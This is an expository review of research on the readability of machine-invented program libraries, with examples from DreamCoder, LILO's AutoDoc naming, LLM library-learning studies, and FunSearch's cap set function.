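unfold_list(f, xs, p) = (unfold xs (λ (u) (f (cdr u))) car p)
```

The function moves along a list, outputs the first element at each step, and stops when the test `p` succeeds. After each step, it applies `f` to the rest of the list. If `f` leaves its input unchanged, the function copies the list up to the stopping point. If `f` is `cdr`, the function skips every second element, so `[5 6 7 8]` becomes `[5 7]`. A programmer would probably write these as two functions with two names, or leave `f` out. An extra input like `f` makes sense for compression because it lets one definition serve programs that differ only at that spot.

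Finally, libraries change between rounds of learning. Grand and colleagues report that many functions stay the same when LILO rebuilds its library, but some disappear, and a reader who has worked out what those do has to start over with their replacements. Libraries also differ between runs. Ellis and colleagues ran DreamCoder five times on equations from physics, and the best run solved 93.3% of them, while the average was 84.3%. They advise looking at the run that solved the most when the aim is to find the best library, so a library printed in a paper may be one of several that the system produced.

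### What the complaints rest on

Most published complaints about readability come from researchers looking at code. Grand and colleagues remark that deciphering DreamCoder's libraries takes domain expertise and knowledge of lambda calculus. They offer no experiment with readers to support this. The need for lambda calculus is clear from the notation, but the need for domain expertise is harder to judge without comparing how well experts and newcomers read the same library.

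Ellis and colleagues also based their doubts about the "s-curve" and "arc" routines on inspection. They used the phrase "long and cryptic" to criticize code without a library, so it doesn't support the claim that invented functions are hard to read.

Researchers who applied DreamCoder to other problems have mostly judged it by what it solves. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, adapted it to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule that transforms colored grids. They wrote a new starting language, PeARL, and solved three times as many puzzles as Alford and colleagues had in an earlier attempt with DreamCoder. Alford and colleagues had chosen 36 of the easier puzzles and supplied five primitives. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that the earlier system solved some of these and "successfully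 created new primitives". This shows that DreamCoder can invent functions for grid puzzles, but not that a person could read them.

The measurements in this work are about machines. They include the number of calls in a program, the correlation between depth and solved problems, and how much unlabeled functions hurt a language model's performance. The last is the closest to a test of reading, and it supports the idea that missing names matter. It can't show how much missing names hinder a person, who can spend an hour on a definition or try it on a few inputs.

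### Hand-written libraries are deep too

Defenders of learned libraries can point out that layers keep the programs at the top short. Few people would rather read the sorting or list-subtraction program written out in primitives. Hand-written software also has many layers. A Python programmer who calls `sorted` relies on layers of code that most programmers never open. Hand-written libraries can also be large. According to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, the best solver in the 2019 ARC competition used 142 functions that its author wrote by hand, compared with 11 functions in DreamCoder's Lisp library.

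Depth alone is a weak objection to invented functions, because hand-written code is layered too. But hand-written layers usually have names and descriptions, and often years of use by other people, so a reader can stop at almost any of them. How hard the code is to read depends on the number of layers between the top line and the nearest function the reader recognizes and trusts, which may be much smaller than the total depth.

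Some of DreamCoder's libraries do well by this standard. In the physics experiment, DreamCoder first invented vector operations, such as the inner product, and then used them to build a general inverse-square law, which served for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. A physicist can understand each of these functions without reading the definitions beneath it, because they are all in the textbooks already, while someone who meets `unfold_list` has to keep reading the definitions it is built from.

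## Do learning systems invent the functions people would choose?

DreamCoder's inverse-square law and babble's polygon function are easy to recognize, but the systems' developers chose those examples. Better evidence comes from asking people which of two libraries they prefer, or from comparing a system's functions with the ones people come up with for the same job.

### Which library do people prefer?

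Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of preferences in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. Their system, Librarian, has a language model propose several ways to rewrite a group of Python programs around shared functions. It discards proposals that pass fewer tests than the original code and keeps the one with the shortest description length. Librarian calculates this length from the probability that a language model assigns to the code, so conventional code can score well even if it is a few symbols longer. The researchers chose this measure because minimizing raw size can produce incomprehensible code, as it famously does in "Perl golf", where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task in the language Perl.

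One study compared 19 pairs of rewrites. The two rewrites in each pair covered the same three contest programs but used different libraries, and both passed all the tests. Four judges picked the better rewrite in each pair. Description length agreed best with their preferences, followed closely by a count of tokens, the words and symbols that make up the code.

This result is weak evidence. The judges had written the paper, although they didn't know how the rewrites had scored. Their instructions put the reusability of the functions first and listed readability as one item among several, so the test mostly measured taste in library design. The pairs included the rewrites with the highest and lowest scores, where a difference in quality should be easiest to see. With only 19 cases, a measure unrelated to the judges' taste would match at least 13 verdicts about 8% of the time by chance. Only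 the cases in which description length and token count favor different rewrites can show which measure is better. The test does suggest that when two libraries differ a lot in description length, people who think about code as the researchers do tend to prefer the shorter one.

In the main experiments, Librarian rewrote collections of 30 contest programs. Its libraries had about ten functions each, and programs called each function 5.2 times on average. But 38% of the functions were used only once, so the rest must have averaged nearly eight uses. Unlike a plain symbol count, Librarian's score can favor single-use functions, perhaps because a long program is more predictable to a language model when broken into conventional pieces. Kovačič and colleagues list as a limitation that compression may not go together with reuse.

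### People save helpers for tasks they expect

In the experiments of *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, people built their own libraries while reconstructing black-and-white patterns on a 10-by-10 grid. They combined a few basic shapes using seven operations, such as adding, subtracting or mirroring shapes. They could save anything they built as a "helper" and use it in later patterns.

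Thirty people worked through 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one by a single operation. Another thirty worked through 16 patterns that came in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden component, and every group combined its component with a basic shape in the same four ways: adding the shape, subtracting it, keeping only the overlap, and inverting the component before adding the shape. Nobody told the participants about the groups.

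Of the 60 participants, 58 saved helpers. They needed about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine to build the same patterns from the basic shapes alone. The number of steps stayed roughly flat as the patterns became more complex.

The researchers gave the same patterns to six computer models. One had no library, three built libraries out of past solutions in different ways, and two used the language model GPT-5.2 to write Python helpers. Three of the six, including the one without a library, failed to finish the patterns. The most important of the three that finished worked like DreamCoder, saving the helpers that best compressed the solutions so far. The researchers then measured how much each library would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including patterns still to come.

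On the first sequence, people's helper functions and the compressor's were both close to the best possible choice in hindsight. On the grouped sequence, people's helper functions were still close to the best choice, but those of the compressor and the language models were worse.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the hidden component has 5 symbols and the first pattern in the group adds a basic shape to it, for a total of 7. Like Stitch, the compressor scores a helper by multiplying its size by the number of past programs that contain it. After the first pattern, the whole pattern scores 7 × 1 = 7 and the component scores 5 × 1 = 5, so a compressor that can save one helper saves the whole pattern. Over all four patterns, the component would score 5 × 4 = 20, while the whole pattern, which never recurs, would still score 7. Someone who has noticed that patterns come in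 groups of four can save the component right away. The compressor ranks the component higher only after the second pattern, when half the group is over and the library already contains a helper that won't be used again.

People often write functions with future tasks in mind. A programmer who has written a function for reading dates in one file may expect the next file to use another format, and so make the format an input. Nothing in the existing code requires the extra input, so a system that compresses past programs wouldn't add it. A learned library may also contain functions that fit old tasks closely and that a person would have thrown away.

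The evidence that people compress future tasks is indirect. The researchers defined a learner that does this but didn't build it, so they showed that the other models fall short without testing whether this one would match people. They also judged people by the most popular helpers across all 30 participants, which averages out individual mistakes, so a typical person's library was probably worse than the pooled one.

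### Drawing by hand

*Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction* (Tian, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) compared people with a version of DreamCoder. About a hundred people copied figures, presented as letters of an alien alphabet, on a touchscreen. All the figures contained a row of vertical lines. One group practiced on figures with more lines and circles stacked vertically on top of these, and the other on figures with horizontal objects, such as dumbbells and lollipops. Both groups then copied the same 18 ambiguous figures.

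The groups drew these figures differently. Some people in the vertical group drew a line and then immediately added the objects on it, but nobody in the other group did this. To check that people hadn't just become used to moving their hands up and down, the researchers rotated the test figures for a new set of participants. The new vertical group tended to move horizontally, following the structure of the figure.

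The computer model started with lines, circles and operations such as repeating a shape. It invented routines that drew vertical skewers when trained on the vertical figures, and routines that drew horizontal barbells when trained on the others. This is fairly good evidence that compression can produce the same units that people use, at least for clean figures with an obvious repeated structure.

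The library alone was not enough to reproduce how people drew. A program that repeats a line four times doesn't specify whether to start on the left or the right, and people have strong habits about this. The researchers therefore added a motor cost based on where a person starts, how far the hand travels and in which directions it moves. They estimated its weights from people's drawings and used the same weights for both groups, so any difference between the two versions of the model came from the libraries. The combined model matched people better than library learning or motor cost alone, but less well than people in the same group matched each other.

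### Words for the parts of things

Another way to find out which functions people would choose is to look at what they have words for. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) recruited 465 people to write step-by-step instructions for drawing or building 2,000 computer-generated objects, including vehicles, furniture, bridges and castles. There were 250 objects in each of eight categories, and each object had a corresponding program.

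The researchers rewrote these programs with four libraries of increasing abstraction. For nuts and bolts, the most basic library had only lines and circles. The second added polygons, the third added rings of shapes, and the last added nearly complete objects, such as a nut with a ring of holes. The researchers then trained a statistical translation model to learn which words go with which functions, and tested how well it predicted the words in instructions it hadn't seen.

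In most categories, the libraries of intermediate complexity predicted people's words best. People talked about wheels and windows more than about single lines or whole assemblies. These libraries also tended to have the lowest combined cost, which Wong and colleagues define as

```
number of functions in the library + average length of a program
```

The formula above resembles DreamCoder's score but averages program lengths, whereas DreamCoder adds them up. Suppose there are 250 objects, and ten new functions would shorten each object's program by 2 symbols on average. With averaging, the cost rises by 10 − 2 = 8, so the functions aren't worth adding. With adding up, it falls by 2 × 250 − 10 = 490, so they are. A system that adds up lengths over many similar programs will therefore tend to keep inventing functions beyond the level that people have words for. DreamCoder's adjustable weight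 on library size can counteract this, but Wong and colleagues don't offer a general rule for setting it.

The researchers also wrote the four libraries, basing them on the code that had generated the objects. The study therefore gives evidence about which level of abstraction people prefer, but doesn't test whether a learning system would find that level.

In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) watched people develop shared words for block towers. In each of 49 pairs, one person saw a picture of two towers and typed instructions, and the other placed the blocks. The pictures used only three different towers, which each pair saw repeatedly over twelve rounds. The instructions became about eleven words shorter with each repetition. "Block" and "horizontal" became less common, while phrases like "C shape" for a whole tower became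 more common. The wording also diverged between pairs over time, so pairs that described the same unit didn't necessarily use the same name for it.

McCarthy and colleagues modeled this with a library learner like DreamCoder. With no penalty on library size, the best library is a list of every complete scene, and with a large enough penalty the learner adds nothing. At penalties in between, it learned whole towers but also fragments of towers, which people rarely named. To explain how people talk, the model also had to account for how a person giving instructions weighs the effort saved by a short phrase against the risk that the partner won't understand it. DreamCoder and Stitch don't include this risk in their scores.

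### Do systems reuse what they invent?

When programs keep calling a function, that is at least a sign that it captures something general. Researchers disagree about how often such reuse happens in systems that use language models. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems whose developers had said that a growing library improved results in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven statements, for use in later proofs. TroVE answers word problems by writing Python programs and stores helper functions.

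LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. In its recorded successful attempts, the language model was given 1,233 of them, but only one appeared word for word in two different solutions. The count is six if it includes lemmas that kept only their names. TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, `is_prime` was useful again in two correct answers and `is_perfect_square` in one. When researchers disabled the mode in which TroVE uses its library and gave it extra attempts in other modes, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

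Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the LEGO-Prover test with more recent models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. They found no lemma that two verified proofs had in common. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 proofs contained a supplied lemma word for word, but each of these lemmas served only one theorem. To check whether the models were adapting lemmas rather than copying them, the researchers measured how much of a lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. More text reappeared in a single proof from supplied lemmas than from similar lemmas the model hadn't received, but text from supplied lemmas was no more likely to reappear in two proofs.

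LEGO-Prover and TroVE had looked better than simpler methods partly because they used more computation. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by a method without a library, and its advantage disappeared when both used the same amount. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE answered 20% of questions correctly and the method without a library answered 12%. When the method without a library was given the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, it reached 24%. TroVE reached 25% after Sesterhenn and colleagues corrected an error in how it selects its final answer, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

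Language models may still be able to build reusable libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE are too varied, and that standard Python libraries already cover what the questions have in common. SymPy, for example, has a function that tests whether a number is prime.

*Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) reports a very different figure. In its system, a language model repeatedly rewrites Python programs that generate levels for four simple games, including Sokoban and Lode Runner. Every few rounds, the system extracts helper functions from the best programs into a file that later programs can import. Once programs start using the helpers, the adoption rate stays above roughly 80% in most later rounds, with about 15 to 20 helper calls per program. Many of the helpers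 are ones a programmer would want. A function that checks whether a position lies inside the grid appeared in 28 of the 80 runs with helpers, and functions that ensure there is exactly one player were nearly as common.

Several differences between the systems help explain the gap. All the programs in a game run do the same job, so they all need to check the grid and count players, while each of TroVE's questions may need something new. The programs also descend from one another, and a new version can keep its parent's helper calls. The language model's instructions name the existing helpers and sometimes direct it to replace its own code with calls to them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also count the different problems that a function helps to solve, whereas Siper and colleagues count calls. Twenty calls in successive versions of one program are weaker evidence of generality than two calls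 in programs for unrelated tasks. The helpers seem to help the search, because average results improved in all eight comparisons, but Siper and colleagues didn't test how much each part of the procedure contributed.

Other work on agents that store their own code fits this explanation. In *SkillCraft* (2026), models reuse stored skills 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard ones, which are designed to repeat the same operations more often. In *LAGO* (2026), 79% to 86% of the routines that an agent runs come from its library, but this measures how often the agent retrieves routines, not whether they help. Reuse also varies by model. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), later rounds reused 35% of robot-control tools with Opus, 17% with Sonnet and 9% with GPT-6 Sol, counting both direct and modified reuse.

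*SEAR* (2026), also on robots, reports uneven use of its library, which these averages can hide. The final programs import only 16% to 21% of the library's skill modules, and the most used tenth of skills accounts for 40% to 68% of all uses. A reader of the final programs could therefore skip most of the library if they can tell which parts matter. Separate runs also produced the same concepts under different names, much as McCarthy's pairs of people did.

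A function that is used only once does little to help a reader. Reading a definition saves effort later if the same function comes up again, and several calls with different inputs show which parts of it stay fixed and which vary. With a single call, the reader gets neither benefit and still has to look the function up. Programmers do write single-use functions, but usually to give one step of a long program a descriptive name like `remove_duplicates`. A label like `fn_51` doesn't tell the reader what the step does.

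## Can names and documentation make an invented library readable?

The obvious fix for a label like `fn_51` is a better name, so Grand and colleagues had a language model name and describe the functions in LILO's library, a step they call AutoDoc.

### How AutoDoc names a function

AutoDoc handles the functions one at a time. It first gives the language model the library, including any names and descriptions the model has already written. It then gives the model one unnamed function with its definition, its input and output types, and up to ten solved tasks that use it, each with a sentence in English. One example for `fn_42`, the pattern built from the five vowels, pairs the sentence "if there is vowel replace that with s" with the program `(fn_43 $0 's' fn_42)`. The model named the function `vowel_regex`, where "regex" is short for regular expression, a notation for patterns in text.

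The English sentences probably help the model a lot. The word "vowel" is already in the task, so the model only has to connect it to the right piece of code. Grand and colleagues used sentences generated from a template to match the programs closely. A task with only inputs and outputs, like DreamCoder's list problems, would give the model much less information.

Later names build on earlier ones. `fn_51` calls `fn_42`, `fn_44` and `fn_47`, which already appeared in its definition as `vowel_regex`, `replace_first_occurrence` and `replace_if_match_substring` when the model named it `replace_consonant_with_substring`. A reader can make a fair guess at what `(replace_consonant_with_substring 'i' 'q' $0)` does, but couldn't tell from the name that the function only replaces a consonant at the start of a word.

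The prompt tells the model to leave the name blank if it can't think of a good one, but neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4, the two models that Grand and colleagues tried, ever did. Every function therefore gets a name, even if it doesn't express a clear idea. One drawing function became `pen_forward_rotate_move_pen_forward_rotate`, which only restates its code. Grand and colleagues did the same when they used the "three plus a product" function from Stitch as an example in another prompt and called it `multiply_and_add_three`. Names like these save the reader from looking up the definition, but add no information to it.

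### What the names did for a language model

Grand and colleagues tested the names by having a language model solve new tasks, with and without the library. The figures below are average percentages of tasks solved over three runs, without the enumerative search that the full system also uses.

| Kind of task | No library | Unnamed functions | Documented functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| String editing | 76.13 | 53.20 | 62.93 |
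| Questions about scenes | 88.67 | 85.76 | 88.03 |
| Drawing | 32.13 | 21.02 | 21.02 |

With a library of unnamed functions, the model scored 22.93 points lower on string editing, 2.91 lower on scene questions and 11.11 lower on drawing than it did with no library. (The paper's text gives the string-editing loss as 30.60, but that is the gap between the best runs, while the other two losses it reports are gaps between averages.) Adding documentation raised the score by 9.73 points on string editing and 2.27 on scene questions, but did not improve it on drawing. In all three domains, the model still did worse with the documented library than with no library.

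The string-editing result is the most convincing because the gain is larger than the typical variation between runs. On scene questions, the 2.27-point difference is about two tasks out of 103, much smaller than the variation between runs. The drawing scores varied so widely that an average of three runs can't show whether the names helped or hurt.

The full LILO system, which adds enumerative search, solved 48.95% of the drawing tasks, compared with 37.84% for a model with the same search but no library. On the other two kinds of task, the difference was less than half a percentage point. But the search doesn't use names, and Grand and colleagues didn't run the full system without AutoDoc, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on drawing comes from the documentation.

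These figures all measure how well a language model uses the library. Grand and colleagues say that AutoDoc also makes the library more readable for people, but they report no test with human readers. They base the claim on their own reading of selected functions, where they also found mistakes.

### Wrong descriptions that spread

The drawing library contains `fn_27`, which draws a polygon with a given side length and number of sides. The model named it `turtle_loop_move_rotate`, after the "turtle", the pen that moves around the page in the drawing language Logo. The name is accurate, but it only lists the steps, so the reader has to work out that they produce a polygon.

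`fn_34` calls this function with the side length fixed at two units, so every side it draws is the same length. The model named it `double_length_loop_move_rotate` and wrote that the length doubles with each pass through the loop. A reader who believed this would expect a five-sided figure to be a spiral, with a last side 16 times as long as the first.

Grand and colleagues blame mistakes like this on the one-at-a-time procedure, in which the model repeats a statement that fits one function when describing others. Their example is the phrase "incrementing the angle of each side on each iteration", which they attribute to `fn_27`, but their printed library has it under `fn_29`, which draws a row of pentagons. The model then wrote that the angle of rotation increases with each pass in two snowflake functions. In their code, the turn between arms is constant, and in `fn_34` the length grows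 instead.

The string-editing library shows more clearly how a mistake spreads between descriptions. In its patterns, `'.'` matches any letter, so splitting a word at `'.'` gives a list of its letters. The model misread the dot as a literal period and wrote in its description of `fn_44` that periods separate the substrings. Five later descriptions repeat the mistake. One is for `fn_49`, whose own definition has no dot, so the model probably copied the phrase from the description of a function that `fn_49` calls.

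The library for scene questions has another kind of mistake. `fn_60` picks out the metal objects in a scene, but the model named it `filter_objects_by_material` and wrote that it returns the objects of "the specified material". The function doesn't take a material as input. Someone who reads the program `(filter_objects_by_color clevr_blue (filter_objects_by_material $0))` can't tell that it looks for blue metal objects.

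An unnamed function at least makes it obvious that the reader has to look up the definition. A plausible name suggests that this isn't necessary, so a reader is unlikely to notice if the name is wrong. It helps to treat a name as a claim about the code that may be false.

### How much names matter to people

Good names help people read code. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found semantic errors in short pieces of code about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared when they looked for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding what the code does. *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) describes a smaller experiment in which people understood functions better in five of six cases when intermediate results had meaningful names.

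That experiment also included a sorting function that the names didn't improve. The researchers had stored the result of a comparison under the name `isGreater`, and they concluded afterwards that most programmers wouldn't have made a separate variable for it. Likewise, a name can't do much for an invented function if a reader would never have treated that code as a unit.

Names that programmers choose aren't always good either. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson had nine professional developers work out what six functions from real software did, with either the original variable names or single letters. In three of the six functions, the original names made no significant difference because they were poor or even misleading. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), the names were misleading enough,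 presumably unintentionally, to be worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet.

Names matter less when the task is to predict a function's output. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reuse the results of an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students each saw a short Python or JavaScript function with a specific input and had to give the exact output. The students were right 40.46% of the time with the original names, 38.68% with uninformative names and 38.02% with misleading ones. Scrambling the order in which the code runs lowered the figure more, to 34.15%. The functions had fewer than 15 lines, so a student could trace them step by step and ignore the names. Someone who wants to know what a whole library is for can't trace every function this way.

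Nobody appears to have run an experiment like these on a library that a system invented and a model named. The closest work is on decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from a compiled program after the original names are lost. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether machine-generated names and types help people understand such code. A similar study could show some readers `fn_51` and others `replace_consonant_with_substring`, then ask both groups what the function does to a few sample words.

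### What false names do to language models

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of missing and false names in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They replaced the names in working code with either placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or names from an unrelated program, without changing what the code did. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct description of the code and a description of the unrelated program.

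GPT-4o mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with the original names and equally often with placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with the false names. The older GPT-3.5 scored 92.84% with the original names, 81.35% with placeholders and 52.39% with the false names, which is close to chance. When the task was instead to identify a variable's type, and the surrounding code was enough to determine it, changing the variable's name made little difference.

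Placeholders hurt GPT-3.5 in this test, but not GPT-4o mini. LILO's tests used models from 2023 or earlier, with OpenAI's Codex writing programs and GPT-3.5 naming functions, so a newer model might lose less than 22.93 points from unnamed functions. False names still hurt GPT-4o mini a lot, but those names were far from the truth. AutoDoc's mistakes are mostly close to the truth, so their effect may not be the same size.

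*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on two programs containing deliberately wrong names. When the code was readable, the model corrected the wrong names every time. When the code had been scrambled first, it kept them in all 12 runs that asked for a clean-up, including runs that told it to check each name. It often wrote a correct comment beside the wrong name. The wrong names mostly disappeared when the prompt asked for a fresh version of the program instead. The study has a single author and covers only two programs, but it suggests that asking a model to double-check its names isn't a reliable safeguard.

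### Checking a description by rebuilding the function

A more reliable check is to have someone rebuild the function from its description alone, then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

AutoDoc's description of `fn_43`, which it named `replace_substr`, fails this check. The name is fine. But the description has the function taking a text, the part to replace and the replacement, in that order. The code takes the replacement before the part to replace. For single letters, the two versions in Python are:

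```python
def original(text, new, old):
    return text.replace(old, new)

def rebuilt(text, old, new):
    return text.replace(old, new)
```

Given `"daddy"`, `"y"` and `"d"`, the original returns `"yayyy"` and the rebuilt function returns `"daddd"`. With `"cat"` in place of `"daddy"`, both return `"cat"`, so the mistake shows up only on some inputs.

The name `replace_first_occurrence`, which the model gave to `fn_44`, also fails. Given "banana", "a" and "o", a function rebuilt from that name would replace the first "a" with "o" and return "bonana". `fn_44` itself removes the first letter of the text, whatever it is, and puts the other two inputs in front of the rest, so it returns "oaanana".

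Researchers have automated this kind of check. *Clover* (2023) has a language model generate code from a specification and compares the generated code's outputs with those of the original. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents Documentary, a tool that also uses the differences to improve the description. It generates code from the current description, compares it with the original, and revises the description until the two versions match or it reaches a limit on attempts. But the same language model writes the code and judges whether the versions are equivalent. If it treats `'.'` as a period, it may make the same mistake in both roles, a problem that running the code avoids.

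Weaker checks miss most of AutoDoc's mistakes. *DocAgent* (2025) measures truthfulness as the share of functions and other components mentioned in a description that exist. This catches references to made-up functions, but `fn_34`'s description would pass even though the doubling it describes never happens. Another common check scores a description by how much its wording overlaps with one written by a person. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) reports a manual check of 540 comments written by a language model, and warns that even comments with high overlap scores can be misleading. It uses test runs to find the false ones.

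Rebuilding a function from its description is also an imperfect test of the description. If the rebuilt function gives different results from the original, the description may be false or vague, or the person or model rebuilding it may have made a mistake. If the results match, the description is accurate on the inputs tried, but it may not be helpful. A description that recites the code line by line would pass easily, and so would the one for `turtle_loop_move_rotate`, which never mentions polygons.

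Testing whether names and documentation help requires people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which a language model names patterns that researchers found in large amounts of text. It warns that a model can give a fluent name to a pattern that people wouldn't recognize as a concept. To rule this out, the researchers checked whether someone could recover a meaning from the evidence for each pattern, and whether the model's name captured that meaning at least as well as names that people wrote independently. A similar test for an invented library would show programmers the uses of `fn_36` without its name and ask them to name it. If they can't agree on what it is for, the problem is the function itself.

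### Models that write the whole library

In 2023, a language model could name functions but wasn't much good at inventing them. When Grand and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent functions in place of Stitch, only 19% of its proposals were valid code, and the valid ones barely shortened the programs. Language models now often write the functions too.

In *From Abstraction to Action* (2026), a model decides which abstractions a task needs, writes the functions with runnable examples, and then writes the documentation. A model that later uses the library sees only this documentation, which is meant for language models rather than people. The researchers repeated the process to produce three libraries. Two covered roughly the same abstractions, but one of the two treated the game board as a rectangular grid, which it isn't, and did worse than having no library. Rebuilding the functions from their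 descriptions would probably not have revealed the error, since a description can match its code exactly while both are wrong about the board.

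## What did people learn from the programs found by FunSearch and AlphaDev?

FunSearch and AlphaDev, two systems from Google DeepMind, each search for a single program that does one job well, rather than building a library. In 2023, researchers used them to set records on problems people had worked on for decades, then read some of the winning programs to find out why they worked. This suggests a practical way to test readability, by checking whether someone who studies a machine-made program learns an idea they can state in general terms and use again.

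### How FunSearch works

FunSearch is an evolutionary search that repeatedly changes programs, scores them by running them, and keeps the better ones. A person first writes a scorer, which measures how good a solution is, and a skeleton, which is a complete program except for one small function (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023).

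FunSearch's main example is the cap set problem, which concerns vectors of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if, in every position, their entries are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. The card game Set is the case n = 4. Its 81 cards are the vectors, and the largest group of cards without a valid "set" has 20. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

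In simplified form, the skeleton is:

```python
def solve(n):
    capset = []
    for v in sorted(all_vectors(n), key=lambda v: priority(v, n), reverse=True):
        if can_be_added(v, capset):
            capset.append(v)
    return capset

def priority(v, n):
    return 0.0
```

The program scores every vector with a function called `priority`, goes through them from highest score to lowest, and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. At the start, `priority` gives every vector the same score. FunSearch rewrites only this function.

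In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function and puts them in a prompt in order of score, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. It then adds the first line of `priority_v2`, and a language model called Codey writes the rest. FunSearch runs the skeleton with the new function and stores the function with its score. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set. Codey isn't trained during the search, so all the progress is in the stored functions. The published results took around a million samples from the model.

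FunSearch stores its functions in ten separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the worst five and restarts each with the best function from one of the others. This keeps the search from converging early on one mediocre idea.

FunSearch also favors short programs, but only among those that score the same on every test. It groups these together, picks a group by its score, and then picks a function from the group, with better odds for shorter ones. (The pseudocode in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* has a sign error that would favor longer ones, but its heading and the main text make the intention clear.) The skeleton probably does more to keep the functions short, because it leaves little to write. FunSearch evolves at most 10 to 20 lines, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev,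 Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

### Reading the record cap set

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors, and mathematicians had built it by combining smaller cap sets. FunSearch found one with 512 vectors, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes.

Written a little more compactly, and with the numbers for eight dimensions filled in, the function that produced the 512 vectors begins like this, where `v` is the vector:

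```python
score = 8
zeros = v.count(0)
if zeros == 0:
    score += 64
    for i in (1, 2, 3):
        if v[i] == v[-i]:
            score *= 1.5
```

The first line starts the score at 8. The second counts the zeros in the vector, although the original name for this number, `el_count`, suggests a count of all the entries. If there are no zeros, the score rises by 64 to 72. The loop then compares entries in mirrored positions. Python counts positions from 0, and `v[-1]` means the last entry, so the loop compares positions 1 and 7, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 5. Each match multiplies the score by 1.5. The vector `1 2 1 1 2 1 1 2` matches in all three places, so its score is now 243.

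The bonus for having no zeros makes mathematical sense. If three vectors contain only 1s and 2s, their entries in any position can't all be different, so the vectors form a line only if they are identical. All 256 vectors without zeros could therefore go into a cap set together. The record set contains only half of them, along with 384 vectors that have zeros.

The rest of the function deals mostly with those other vectors and is much harder to understand. It goes through the entries in order, adding 1 for each nonzero entry and multiplying the score, for each zero, by a factor that depends on how many zeros came before. As a result, `1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0` scores 192 and its mirror image scores 132. A reader can work out any score this way, but it is hard to tell from the arithmetic which vectors will end up in the set. That also depends on the skeleton, which skips any vector that would complete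 a line.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues studied the code alongside its output. They looked at the 512 vectors in the order the program had added them and saw that the first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. To find out which half of the possible zero-free vectors the program had chosen, they returned to the code and saw that it compares entries in mirrored positions. They called a match a "reflection" and found that the zero-free vectors in the set are exactly those with at least two reflections.

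After more analysis of the vectors, the researchers wrote a new program that builds the set directly, as four groups of 128. The first group follows the rule just given. The other three also use reflections or restrictions on where the nonzero entries can go, but they rely on 32 combinations of positions that the researchers simply listed. The new program is far clearer than the discovered function, but it doesn't explain why those 32 combinations work.

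The researchers also noticed from the code that the new cap set strongly resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, which Raymond Hill found by hand and published in 1973. Both sets combine half of the zero-free vectors, chosen by reflections, with vectors whose nonzero entries are in listed positions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this shared pattern might extend to higher dimensions, but they don't extend it themselves.

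### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension n. They measure this by the capacity, which is the upper limit, as n grows, of the largest cap set's size raised to the power 1/n. Any cap set's size raised to the power 1/n is a lower bound on the capacity. The Hill cap, with 112 vectors in six dimensions, gives a bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. The new set, with 512 vectors in eight dimensions, gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, so it doesn't improve the lower bound.

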